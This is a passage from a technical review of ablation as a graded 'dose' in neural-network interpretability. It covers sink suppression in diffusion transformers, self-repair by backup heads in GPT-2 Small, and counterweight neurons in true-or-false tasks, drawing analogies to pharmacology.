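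However, the five points share the same prompts and seeds, which means they are not independent. An unrepresentative set of prompts would shift all of them together, so the negative mean change in ImageReward at all five points is only weak evidence of harm.

When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but also with every other value in the interval. Smaller and noisier experiments have wider intervals, which include zero more easily. To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to choose a margin and show that the whole interval lies inside it. Wu and Summa chose margins but applied them only to the means. Nine of the ten intervals in the table extend beyond these margins, all except ImageReward at η = 0.5. At full suppression, the data are compatible with a loss of 0.12 in ImageReward. Intact image generators of this kind score a little under 1, so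 that would be about an eighth of the score.

The main experiment is much more precise. With 553 prompts and full suppression of the top sink in layer 12, CLIP-T changed by −0.0005, with an interval from −0.0017 to +0.0007. The whole interval is within the 0.002 margin, which is good evidence that the effect on CLIP-T is negligible. When Wu and Summa suppressed sinks in three layers at once, the interval ran from −0.0001 to +0.0020, just reaching the margin. The precise result covers only full suppression, and the curve between the endpoints is based on 32 prompts. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, summarises the finding as sink suppression having no effect on text-image alignment, which is fair for the main experiment but too strong for the sweep.

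### The images changed anyway

Suppressing the sinks did change the images. Wu and Summa measured the change with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where zero means identical. Masking the top sink in every head of layer 12 gave an LPIPS of 0.347, compared with 0.053 for masking a random token. The layout, viewpoint and style often changed while the requested subject remained. With their code installed but switched off, the images matched the originals pixel for pixel, so the software was not causing the difference.

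The paper likens the overall shift to that from changing the scheduler, the procedure that sets the denoising steps. But on its measure of distance between sets of images, a new random seed scored 115, a scheduler change scored 331, and sink suppression scored between 432 and 996. The CLIP-T curve can therefore be flat even when suppression has a large effect on the image.

The number of sinks masked is a second dose scale, and one quality score did fall as that number rose. Using 64 prompts, Wu and Summa compared sink masking with random masking on HPS-v2, another model of human preferences. They found no clear difference with one token masked, but sink masking lowered the score by 0.005 more than random masking did with ten tokens masked, and by 0.020 more with 50. The intervals for both of these differences exclude zero. CLIP-T showed no clear change even with 50 tokens masked, although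 its interval ran from −0.008 to +0.004.

### Could the score have fallen?

A flat curve may mean that the ablated part is unimportant. It may also mean that the score was already at its floor or ceiling, that other components compensated (as with the name-mover heads in the next section), or that the intervention did not affect the part it was meant to ablate.

In Juli Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (October 2026), GPT-2 Small answered none of 200 simple addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the right answer could still fall. Huang had selected five heads for their effect on a copying task, and the paper's figures imply that ablating one of them lowered the log-probability on the addition questions by 0.27 on average, which cuts the probability of the right answer by about a quarter. A plot of accuracy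 would have been flat at zero, and a reader might have concluded that the heads had nothing to do with arithmetic. The model scored 99.5% on the copying task, so close to the maximum that accuracy could hide damage there too.

The sink study's flat curve is informative only if CLIP-T and ImageReward would have fallen had something important broken. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that ImageReward would have. One of the models it studies, Infinity-2B, builds an image from coarse to fine, and its main sink is the first token, which represents the whole canvas. Removing that token from almost the start of generation lowered ImageReward from 0.98 to −0.81 and GenEval, a score for whether the image contains the requested objects, numbers and colours, from 64.6 to 11.4. ImageReward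 can therefore register severe damage, but the damage may not be due to the token's role as a sink, since the token also carries the coarse image.

CLIP-T has no such check, because Wu and Summa report only changes close to zero for it. They used GenEval's prompts but not its score, which is better suited than CLIP-T to catching a wrong colour or a missing object. When Li, Yang and colleagues removed three sink tokens from FLUX.1, another diffusion transformer, GenEval fell from 67.1 to 64.8 while ImageReward rose slightly. They give no interval for the drop, so it may be noise, but a broad similarity score could miss a small loss of this kind.

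The flat curve may also not extend to the sinks of other diffusion transformers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, which wraps each prompt in the formatting of a chat message. On short prompts, five formatting tokens received 76% of the attention that image tokens paid to text. These tokens carry almost no information about the prompt when they enter the image generator, but they pick it up from the image tokens in the first two layers. Blocking that transfer made the requested object disappear. This does not conflict with Wu and Summa's result, because they changed what other tokens take from the sinks rather than what the sinks take in. But it is risky to assume that a sink carries no information about the prompt because it began as a formatting token.

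### Did the intervention reach its target?

The last explanation for a flat curve is a faulty intervention. One example is the mistake described in the background section, where code zeroed a mixture of heads instead of a single head. The resulting scores were almost unrelated to the correct ones (r = 0.057, and 0.001 in the smaller model DistilGPT2). Huang found the mistake in existing code during an audit. It is easy to miss because the code runs normally and changes the model's output. Sweeping the strength would not have exposed it, since every dose would have been applied to the same wrong mixture of heads. Huang's remedy is an automatic test that the code zeroes the chosen head's values and leaves all others unchanged.

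Drug researchers call the equivalent check target engagement, meaning evidence that a drug binds to the molecule it is supposed to act on. Without it, a failed trial is hard to interpret. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, a 2014 review of Alzheimer's drugs, says the worst outcome of a large trial is that the drug does not help and nobody measured engagement, so the trial has not tested the underlying idea either. Engagement had not been established for most of the drugs in the review. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, a 2026 review of stroke treatments, recommends against running a large trial of a drug that fails to engage its target. If a drug engages the target without any benefit, the review recommends that researchers doubt the target.

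Aprepitant, which blocks the brain's NK1 receptors, is a well-supported example of a flat drug curve. In brain scans of healthy volunteers, doses above 100 mg a day occupied more than 90% of the receptors in one brain region (*The Significance of NK1 Receptor Ligands and Their Application*). In one depression trial, the 80 mg and 160 mg doses differed from placebo by only −0.4 and −0.1 points on a symptom scale (Oberpichler-Schwenk, *Aprepitant gegen Depression unwirksam*). The established antidepressant paroxetine differed by −2.9 points in the same trial, so the scale could detect an improvement.

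Rupniak and Kramer (2017), in *NK1 receptor antagonists for depression*, argue that the doses may nonetheless have been too low, and others have suggested that such drugs need to block close to 100% of the receptors. The occupancy needed depends on the drug. According to *PET in the characterization of immune diseases and development of therapeutics*, 5–10% is sometimes enough for a drug that activates a receptor, but a drug that blocks it may need 90–95%.

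Ablation has an advantage here, because researchers can read a network's internal values directly and usually remove a signal completely. In their main experiment, Wu and Summa confirmed that the top sink's share of attention in layer 12 fell from 9.47% to less than 0.001%. Their check for the sweep is less reassuring, because they measured the reported 44,000-fold reduction on the first token in the sequence, which is the top sink in fewer than 0.2% of cases. If the sweep suppressed that token instead of the real sinks, its flat curve shows only that the model can do without the first token.

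## Name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small: a small, gradual loss and the backups behind it

The best-documented case of other parts of a network compensating for an ablated one involves the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that supply the missing name in the Mary-and-John task. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of the sentence, while "John" is the subject.

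*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains what the 26 attention heads in the circuit for this task do. Together they find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the remaining one. Three of the heads, the name-movers, do most of the last step. At the final position, where the model predicts the next token, they attend mainly to the indirect object and copy it to the output.

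In their tests, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy on the same task, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name has the highest logit of all tokens. The experiments below measure the difference between the two names' logits, which doesn't require defining a correct answer.

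### The discovery of self-repair

To check for name-movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the three known ones at once. The margin fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that had begun to affect the logits directly, and named the eight with the largest effect backup name-movers. In the intact model, four of these heads had resembled name-movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the subject. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

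In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. When they ablated middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss in the top token's logit. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and some later MLP layers, which normally push that logit down, pushed it down less.

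Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the drop in the correct token's logit expected from removing a head's direct contribution, minus the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

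Perhaps 30% of this self-repair comes from layer normalisation rather than backup heads. In this step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every other contribution slightly larger.

### Turning the name-movers down by degrees

All of these experiments used full ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Zhiren Gong and colleagues also tested partial strengths. They multiplied the output of all three name-movers by 1 − *a*, so that *a* = 1 is zero ablation. They averaged the results over four samples of prompts built from one sentence template. In the table, the margin retained uses a floor of zero, and output size is the length of a head's output vector relative to the intact model. The last column is the average additional margin lost by also ablating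 one backup.

| Strength *a* | Margin | Margin retained | Output size, backups | Output size, random heads | Further loss per backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.583 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 2.502 | 96.9% | 1.038 | 1.002 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 | 94.5% | 1.077 | 1.003 | 0.076 |
| 0.75 | 2.398 | 92.8% | 1.114 | 1.005 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 2.357 | 91.3% | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.104 |

The margin falls at every step, by 0.081 over the first quarter of the range and 0.041 over the last. The curve has no visible threshold or clear plateau, so it would fail Mechanistic Validity's test for a graded response, even though few circuits have better evidence.

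The backups respond almost in proportion to the ablation strength. Their output grows by a little under 4% of its intact size at each step, and ablating one of them lowers the margin more than twice as much at *a* = 1 as at *a* = 0. The random heads' output barely changes in size. Ablating one of them slightly raises the margin at every strength, so they do not become more important as the name-movers weaken.

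These values are all averages over prompts. Because self-repair varies so much between tokens, the margin may not decline smoothly on an individual prompt.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the dose is measured. When Gong and colleagues completely removed the name-movers one after another, the backups' output size rose from 1.000 to 1.031, 1.082 and then 1.150. The steps grew even though the head with the biggest individual effect was removed first. The curve between the same two endpoints therefore accelerates when the dose is the number of heads removed, but is nearly straight when the dose is ablation strength.

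Elsewhere the paper gives a slightly larger loss for complete removal, 0.28 from a margin of 2.57, compared with 0.23 from 2.58 in the sweep. It does not explain the difference, but the intact margins also differ slightly, so the figures probably come from different runs or prompts. Margins vary by about 0.1 between samples of prompts, although the loss should vary less when the intact and ablated margins are measured on the same prompts. The two results are close as proportions, with the model retaining 89% of its intact margin in the first case and 91% in the second.

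### Which heads make up the difference

The loss is small, but the contributions from different parts of the model change a lot. Because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, Gong and colleagues could calculate how much each group of heads contributes directly to the margin before and after complete removal. The row for other parts of the model is the total minus the heads' contributions.

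| Source | Intact | Name-movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backups | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |
| Other parts of the model | +0.261 | +0.218 | −0.043 |
| Total margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The remaining heads make up for about 90% of the lost contribution, and the documented backups account for slightly less than half of that. Some of the rest probably comes from what Wang and colleagues call negative name-movers, heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the name-movers gone, the residual stream contains less of the name for them to counteract. One negative name-mover is repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct contribution rises most.

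The backups' contribution triples while their output grows by only 15%, so most of the increase must come from a change in the output's direction. The backups already contributed 0.567 in the intact model. According to a rival account, covered in the next section, such backups were active all along.

Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers again while holding the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response matters. That drop is only about half of the 1.113 in the table, presumably because other heads compensated for the frozen backups.

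### Conditional co-ablation

Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model is a poor way to find backups, because losing a backup does little harm while the name-movers are working. Conditional co-ablation tests each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the name-movers already ablated. The candidate's score is the size of its effect in the second test minus the size in the first, so a head with large but equal effects scores zero.

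The size of an effect here is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model. Changes to very unlikely tokens therefore hardly count. The variance is zero when every logit rises by the same amount, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The method does not require the right answer, but the researcher has to specify which heads to remove first.

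Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name-movers and checked the ranking against the eight documented backups. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for the first test alone and 0.758 for the second alone. When they replaced the name-movers with other sets of three heads, matched for depth and the size of their effects, the score fell to about 0.40.

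The ranking is weaker at the top, where only four of the first eight heads are documented backups. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues picked the backups by their direct effects after removing the same three heads. Gong and colleagues therefore defined a second reference set of five heads using only measurements from the intact model, and the method scored 0.983 on it.

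A simpler method, which ranks heads by how closely their output size rises and falls with that of the name-movers, does nearly as well on the original eight (0.93) and requires no ablation. However, the two methods pick rather different heads, and ablating those chosen by conditional co-ablation comes closer to reproducing the effect of ablating the documented backups.

Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across four types of head in GPT-2 Small, the score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

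### More damage than the sum of the parts

Ablating the three name-movers lowers the margin by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads together lowers it by 1.30. The effects of ablating each head separately add up to only 0.67, so the joint reduction is 1.9 times their sum.

Researchers who test drug combinations have long disagreed about which baseline to compare the joint effect with. One option, called response additivity, is the sum of the separate effects. Foucquier and Guedj (2015) review it and several others in *Analysis of drug combinations*. *SiCoDEA*, an app for analysing such experiments, divides this sum by the joint effect and treats a result below 1 as synergy. For the eleven heads, the result is 0.67 / 1.30 = 0.52.

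Bliss independence treats the two effects as the probabilities of independent events. Its expected joint effect is E_A + E_B − E_A × E_B, so two drugs that each kill half of the cells should together kill 75% of them. Ablating the name-movers alone removes 10.9% of the intact margin, and ablating the backups alone removes 11.7%. The Bliss formula gives an expected joint loss of 21.3%, close to the 22.6% from simple addition, but the observed loss is 50.6%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a share of the margin is not a probability.

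Loewe additivity compares doses instead of effects. If 10 mg of one drug or 20 mg of another produces a certain effect, then 5 mg of the first with 10 mg of the second should produce it too. More generally, doses *a* and *b* are additive if *a*/*A* + *b*/*B* = 1, where *A* and *B* are the doses of each drug that alone produce the same effect as the combination. This baseline doesn't apply to the joint loss of 1.30, because neither group of heads causes a loss that large on its own, even at full ablation.

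The advantage of Loewe additivity is that a drug combined with itself always comes out as additive. The other two baselines can fail this test. In an example from Foucquier and Guedj, a dose of 4 units has a 25% effect and a dose of 8 has a 91% effect. If someone splits the 8 units between two tubes and treats them as different drugs, response additivity predicts 50% and Bliss independence 44%, so under either baseline the drug appears synergistic with itself. *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology* shows that the sum of the separate effects falls short of the combined effect whenever the dose-response curve gets steeper.

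The factor of 1.9 alone therefore doesn't show that the backups took over from the name-movers. Eleven interchangeable heads could produce the same excess if the model could lose several before its performance dropped much. The better evidence for a takeover is that the backups' outputs changed and preventing the change did further damage.

### Receptor reserve

Pharmacologists call a similar kind of redundancy receptor reserve. In guinea-pig intestine, histamine can produce a nearly maximal response while occupying only about 2% of its receptors (Buchwald, 2025, *Quantification of signal amplification for receptors*). A tissue with a large reserve can lose many receptors before its maximal response falls noticeably. *Methodical Challenges and a Possible Resolution in the Assessment of Receptor Reserve* treats this resistance to receptor loss as the measure of the reserve.

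The 1983 model by Black and Leff describes the effect in two steps. The notation here follows Randáková, Nelic and Jakubík (2023), in *A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model*. At drug concentration A, the number of occupied receptors is

RA = R_T × A / (A + K_A),

where R_T is the total number of receptors and K_A is the concentration that occupies half of them. The response is

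E = Emax × RA / (RA + K_E),

where Emax is the largest response the tissue can give and K_E is the number of occupied receptors that produces half of it. The ratio τ = R_T / K_E measures how well the drug and tissue together turn occupied receptors into a response. At a saturating dose every receptor is occupied, so RA equals R_T and the response is Emax × τ / (1 + τ).

With τ = 9, the response is 90% of the tissue's maximum. Inactivating half of the receptors halves τ to 4.5 and lowers the response to 81.8% of the maximum, about 9% less than before. A more general version of the model raises τ to a power *n*, and these figures assume *n* = 1. With *n* = 2, the loss would be 3.5%.

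The pharmacologist Robert Furchgott used partial inactivation to measure receptor reserve. In *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters*, an irreversible inhibitor leaves a fraction *q* of the receptors working, which multiplies the signal they generate by *q*. Scaling the name-movers' output by 1 − *a* looks like the same operation, so the two curves can be compared directly.

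| Share removed | Response retained, receptors with τ = 9 | Margin retained, name-movers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 94.5% |
| 75% | 76.9% | 92.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 91.3% |

Even without backups, a reserve can also make the damage from removing parts together larger than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Inactivating either half of the receptors reduces the response by 9%, but inactivating both halves eliminates it, a loss more than five times the sum of the two separate losses.

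### Where the parallel fails

The two curves almost coincide when a quarter is removed, and then separate. The receptor curve gets steeper as the receptors run out and reaches zero for every value of τ, because the drug then has nothing to act on. The name-mover curve gets shallower and ends at 91%, because other heads supply most of the missing contribution.

The parallel might still hold if the three name-movers are part of a larger pool of similar heads. Removing all three would then be a partial loss, and a high retained margin would be expected. But the model would still predict a curve that gets steeper, which the measured curve does not show. This mismatch is only weak evidence against the model, because the differences between the steps are small and the paper gives no error bars for them.

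The behaviour of the remaining heads is a more serious problem for the analogy. In the Black and Leff model, inactivating some receptors does not change how the others work. The tissue still responds because it never needed all of them to be occupied. Buchwald objects to the common term "spare receptors" because it suggests a separate pool that is not ordinarily in use. But in GPT-2 Small, ablating the name-movers changes what specific other heads write and triples their direct contribution. A closer parallel would be a tissue with a second type of receptor that becomes more active when the first is blocked.

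Heads beyond the eleven known ones also contribute to the correct answer. With all eleven ablated, the model keeps about half of its margin and still gets 71% of the prompts right.

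## True-or-false neurons: a straight line, and where standard ablations fall on it

When Gong and colleagues turned down the name-movers in GPT-2 Small, the backup heads began to contribute more. The researchers call these heads dormant backups that the ablation activates. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Areeb Ahmad, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Sankarapu argue instead that the compensating parts already oppose the ablated part in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing.

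Ahmad and colleagues draw most of their evidence from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. They took true statements from a collection of known facts and made a false partner for each by changing a single detail, such as swapping one city for another. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. The margin is the average logit for the spellings of "true" minus the average for the spellings of "false", with the order reversed for false statements, so a positive margin always means the model's verdict is right.

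### The one or two neurons at the core

Ahmad and colleagues chose which units to study from the models' weights alone. They multiplied the vector that each unit adds to the residual stream by the matrix that produces the logits, to find the tokens the unit most promotes and most suppresses. They selected the units that had a word for truth or falsity, in any language, among those tokens. This gave 97 units across the four models, of which 67 are MLP neurons and the rest are single directions within the output of a head or an MLP layer.

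They then looked for neurons that support the right verdict on both true and false statements. They found one in Llama 3 and two in each of the other models, which they called the core. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement lowers the margin, summed over both statements in a pair, by 53% to 57%. In Llama 3 the margin falls from 7.78 to 3.67, and the model still gives the right verdict on average.

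Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries more than half of the total effect. However, a swap reverses the core's signal as well as removing it. If every unit in Llama 3 took its value from the partner prompt, the model would treat each statement as its partner, and the margin would go from 7.78 to −7.78, a loss of 200%. Measured against that 200%, the core's share is a little over a quarter, which is still remarkable for one neuron out of more than 450,000.

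### A dose with a sign

Let *p* be a core neuron's activation on the prompt being tested and *q* its activation on the partner prompt. Their midpoint is *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2 and their contrast is *D* = *q* − *p*. Holding the neuron at some value *v* then gives a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / *D*.

If *v* = *p*, then *m* − *v* is half of *D* and the dose is +1, which is the intact model. If *v* = *q*, the dose is −1, which is a full swap. If *v* = *m*, the midpoint, the dose is 0 and the neuron pushes toward neither verdict. A dose below −1 moves the neuron past its partner's value. This is the interpolation scale from the background section in different units. When the partner's value is the replacement, an ablation strength of *a* gives a dose of 1 − 2*a*.

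Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 1 and the contrast is −6, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 1 / (−6) = −1/3, slightly past neutral. If the activations on another pair are 4 and 3, the midpoint is 3.5 and the contrast is −1, so zero ablation gives a dose of −7. The table includes the same two pairs with the false statement as the prompt under test, and a replacement value of 1 as an example of mean ablation.

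| Activation on prompt / on partner | Midpoint | Contrast | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from replacement with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / −2 | 1 | −6 | −0.33 | 0 |
| −2 / 4 | 1 | 6 | +0.33 | 0 |
| 4 / 3 | 3.5 | −1 | −7 | −5 |
| 3 / 4 | 3.5 | 1 | +7 | +5 |

Setting this neuron to zero therefore gives every prompt a different dose, much as the same tablet gives a child more per kilogram than an adult. On the last prompt, it strengthens the neuron's original signal, because the partner's value is 4 and zero is further from that than the prompt's own value of 3.

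Zero ablation moves the activation by 4 in both the first and the third row, even though one of the doses is −7. The doses differ because the formula divides by the contrast. Zero is far outside the range from 3 to 4, but it is an ordinary value for a neuron that reaches −2 on other statements. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the undivided distance instead, and proves that interaction effects, the extent to which one component's effect depends on the state of the others, scale with the distance between the original and replacement activations. By that measure the two interventions are the same size. A later neuron that simply read the core's activation would also respond equally to both.

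### Zero, mean and resample ablation on the scale

For zero ablation the dose is 2*m*/*D*, which is neutral only if the pair's midpoint is zero. Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average. If the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, its mean is near the typical midpoint and the average dose is close to 0. But the dose can still be large on pairs with a small contrast, and its absolute value reaches 5.1 in Ahmad and colleagues' data.

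In resample ablation, the dose depends on the prompt that supplies the replacement. When that prompt comes from the same task, it is equally likely to be a true or a false statement. A statement of the same kind as the original leaves the neuron roughly where it was, at a dose near +1, and one of the opposite kind moves it to a dose near −1. The average dose is neutral, but few individual prompts receive a dose close to neutral. An even split between exactly +1 and −1 would have a variance of 1, and the measured variances are higher, from 1.35 to 2.48. If the replacement comes from unrelated text, the neuron usually ends up near its typical resting value. When that value is close to zero, the result resembles zero ablation with added noise.

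The same spread occurs in the Mary-and-John task. Mean ablation of two name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small gives nearly neutral median doses of 0.03 and 0.00. But the dose falls outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs with one head, compared with 8% with the other.

These differences matter less when a researcher averages over both members of each pair. The table shows that any constant replacement gives the two members equal and opposite doses, so their effects cancel in a network that responds linearly. The differences remain when a researcher uses only true statements or examines prompts one at a time.

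### Measuring one unit while the core is dosed

To find out how later units respond, Ahmad and colleagues nested one intervention inside another. They set the core to a chosen dose on the test prompt and recorded the margin. They then ran the partner prompt with its own core at the same dose and recorded the activation of one later unit. Back on the test prompt, they set the unit to that activation, kept the core at its dose and recorded the margin again. The unit's contribution is the first margin minus the second, which is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. The core's direct effect cancels because its dose is the same in both measurements.

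For doses between +1 and −1, they propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + gain × dose.

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, based on information that reaches the unit by other routes. The gain is the slope. They call a unit with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay.

A made-up neuron shows how a counterweight can seem to repair damage even though its wiring hasn't changed. Suppose the core's activation is +1 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner. A later neuron copies that value, and each unit of its activation lowers the "true" margin by 0.3. In the intact model, it subtracts 0.3 on the true statement. With the partner's activation it would add 0.3, so its contribution is −0.6. With the core at neutral, the later neuron is at zero on both prompts, so its contribution is 0. At a dose of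 −1, its contribution is +0.6. A researcher who compared the intact and fully swapped models would see the neuron switch from lowering the margin to raising it. In the formula, its own contribution is 0 and its gain is −0.6.

The argument that self-repair is "standing" is essentially this example on a larger scale. Ablating the core lowers a counterweight's dose from +1 to around 0. The counterweight's contribution rises by the size of the gain, and the researcher records the rise as compensation.

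### Most units respond, and roughly in a line

Of the 97 units, 81 come after the core and can respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each unit's contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with the same gain for true and false statements but a separate "own" value for each type of statement. The gain differed reliably from zero in 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off. The ratio of 52 to 16 applies only to this list, because the selection favoured units with readable labels.

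A unit counted among the 68 if its gain differed from zero, whether or not its response was a straight line. A unit that switched on abruptly somewhere between neutral and full swap would also have qualified. So 68 is the number of units that respond to the core, and evidence that they respond linearly has to come from elsewhere.

After fixing the lines, Ahmad and colleagues tested them at doses of +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% of the variance in the new measurements in Mistral, 80% in Gemma 2 and 90% in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range of response. This is a fair test of whether the response is smooth, but a weak test of whether it is straight, because the new doses lie between the old ones. Joining the neighbouring measurements reduced the squared error to about a quarter of the line's, and a quadratic curve reduced it to about a sixth. The responses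 therefore bend measurably, but only slightly, and adding a quadratic term typically changes the gain by less than 3%.

We would also expect a roughly straight response if the network between the core and the logits were close to linear. In a perfectly linear network, every later unit would follow the formula exactly. The result is informative mainly because the range is wide. The average response shows no obvious threshold anywhere between the intact value and the opposite one.

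In a linear network, the units' response to dosing two core neurons together would also equal the sum of their responses to dosing each alone, but this holds only approximately. In Mistral, dosing both neurons at lower strengths had more effect than the sum. In Gemma 2, fully swapping both changed the average contribution of the opposing units by 0.43, slightly less than the 0.47 from adding the separate effects.

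### Past the full swap

At doses stronger than −1, only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines. A neuron that suppresses the word "false" in the last layers of Qwen2.5 has the largest gain on the list, at −1.16. The table compares its contribution on true statements with the fitted line.

| Dose | Measured contribution | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.86 | −2.94 |
| −1 | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| −3 | +2.93 | +1.71 |
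| −5 | +3.95 | +4.03 |
| −7 | +4.08 | +6.36 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the general pattern as saturation, and this neuron does level off at about 4, but it first rises above the line. Its contribution increases by 2.36, 3.43, 1.02 and 0.13 over the four steps in the table, so the curve is steepest just after the full swap. The full curve is S-shaped, and the straight part is its lower section. A strong effect at −7 is also weak evidence about ordinary behaviour, since the core is then far outside the range of the pair's own values.

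### Reading the gain from the weights

If the gain is a fixed property of the network, the weights should contain some sign of it. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's write direction in the residual stream aligns with the read directions of each later unit, and compared this with random readers in the same layer. Units with closer alignment tended to have larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.56 in Llama 3, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in the other two models.

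Alignment ranks the units by the size of the gain but does not give the gain's value or show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also misses any influence that travels through attention patterns. It correlates with a unit's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with its gain. This overlap is hard to avoid because, at a dose of +1, the contribution is the sum of the two terms in the formula. Refitting the gains without the intact model preserves most of the correlation but does not fully separate gain from contribution.

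Before instruction tuning, the main counterweights in all four models also move from opposing the verdict to supporting it as the dose goes past neutral, so chat training did not produce the pattern.

Layer normalisation could also explain some of the change, because it can enlarge every remaining contribution after an ablation. It cannot turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one, because it multiplies them all by a positive number. Ahmad and colleagues also measured the size of the stream in three of the models, but not in Mistral. For one strongly responding neuron per model, normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change, and in half of the comparisons it would have pushed the contribution the other way. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, who traced part of self-repair to normalisation, because the check covers only swaps. Deleting a large output tends to shrink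 the stream, whereas a swap puts another output in its place.

### The same test on the name-movers

The true-or-false experiments cover one task, measured at one answer position, and use units that the experimenters chose themselves. Ahmad and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the heads. The core was two of the three name-movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, where the first number is the layer. They used 300 pairs of prompts that differ only in where each name appears.

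Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them have a reliable gain and a response that isn't strongly curved, and all seven are counterweights. Head 10.7, which earlier work had identified as a negative name-mover, has the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.89, and the next largest is −0.13. The third name-mover, which this experiment left free, is also a counterweight to the other two.

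The other negative name-mover, head 11.10, had a curved response that fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding to the core through head 10.7. When they included 10.7 in the core, the response of 11.10 straightened, and the fit improved from an R² of 0.41 to 0.97. A response can therefore curve because a component between the dose and the response was left free to vary.

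Of the eight documented backups, four have reliable negative gains, two sit in the same layer as the core and so cannot respond to it, and two, heads 10.1 and 10.6, have gains within two standard errors of zero. Some of these classifications depend on the method. Choosing the comparison value as in the true-or-false experiments makes all ten late heads qualify. Leaving the intact model out of the fit disqualifies two of the late heads and makes a head in layer 8 qualify, even though the core cannot affect it.

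### Dormant backup or standing opposition?

An ordinary ablation compares only two settings, intact and ablated, and a straight line fits any two points, so it can't show whether a response is linear. One head might respond in proportion to the core, while another might switch on only once the core's signal has reversed.

| Dose | Contribution, proportional head | Contribution, switching head |
|---|---|---|
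| +1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| +½ | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| −½ | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| −1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The heads are identical at +1 and −1 and differ only at doses in between, so the earlier full-ablation studies could not distinguish them.

The strength sweep on the name-movers did include intermediate doses, and the backups responded in nearly equal steps. This favours the proportional reading, because a switch at any one strength would have produced a jump. Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, but their sweep looks very like the line a counterweight would produce.

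However, the sweep's figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts. If each backup switched on abruptly, but at a strength that varied evenly from prompt to prompt, a quarter of the cases would have switched by a strength of 0.25 and half by 0.5, and the average would be a straight line. The true-or-false curves have a similar weakness because they are averages over several hundred pairs. Measuring the dose relative to each pair helps to reveal a switch that happens at the same relative dose on every pair, but a switch whose position varied between pairs would still disappear in the average. Curves for individual prompts could distinguish abrupt switches from gradual change.

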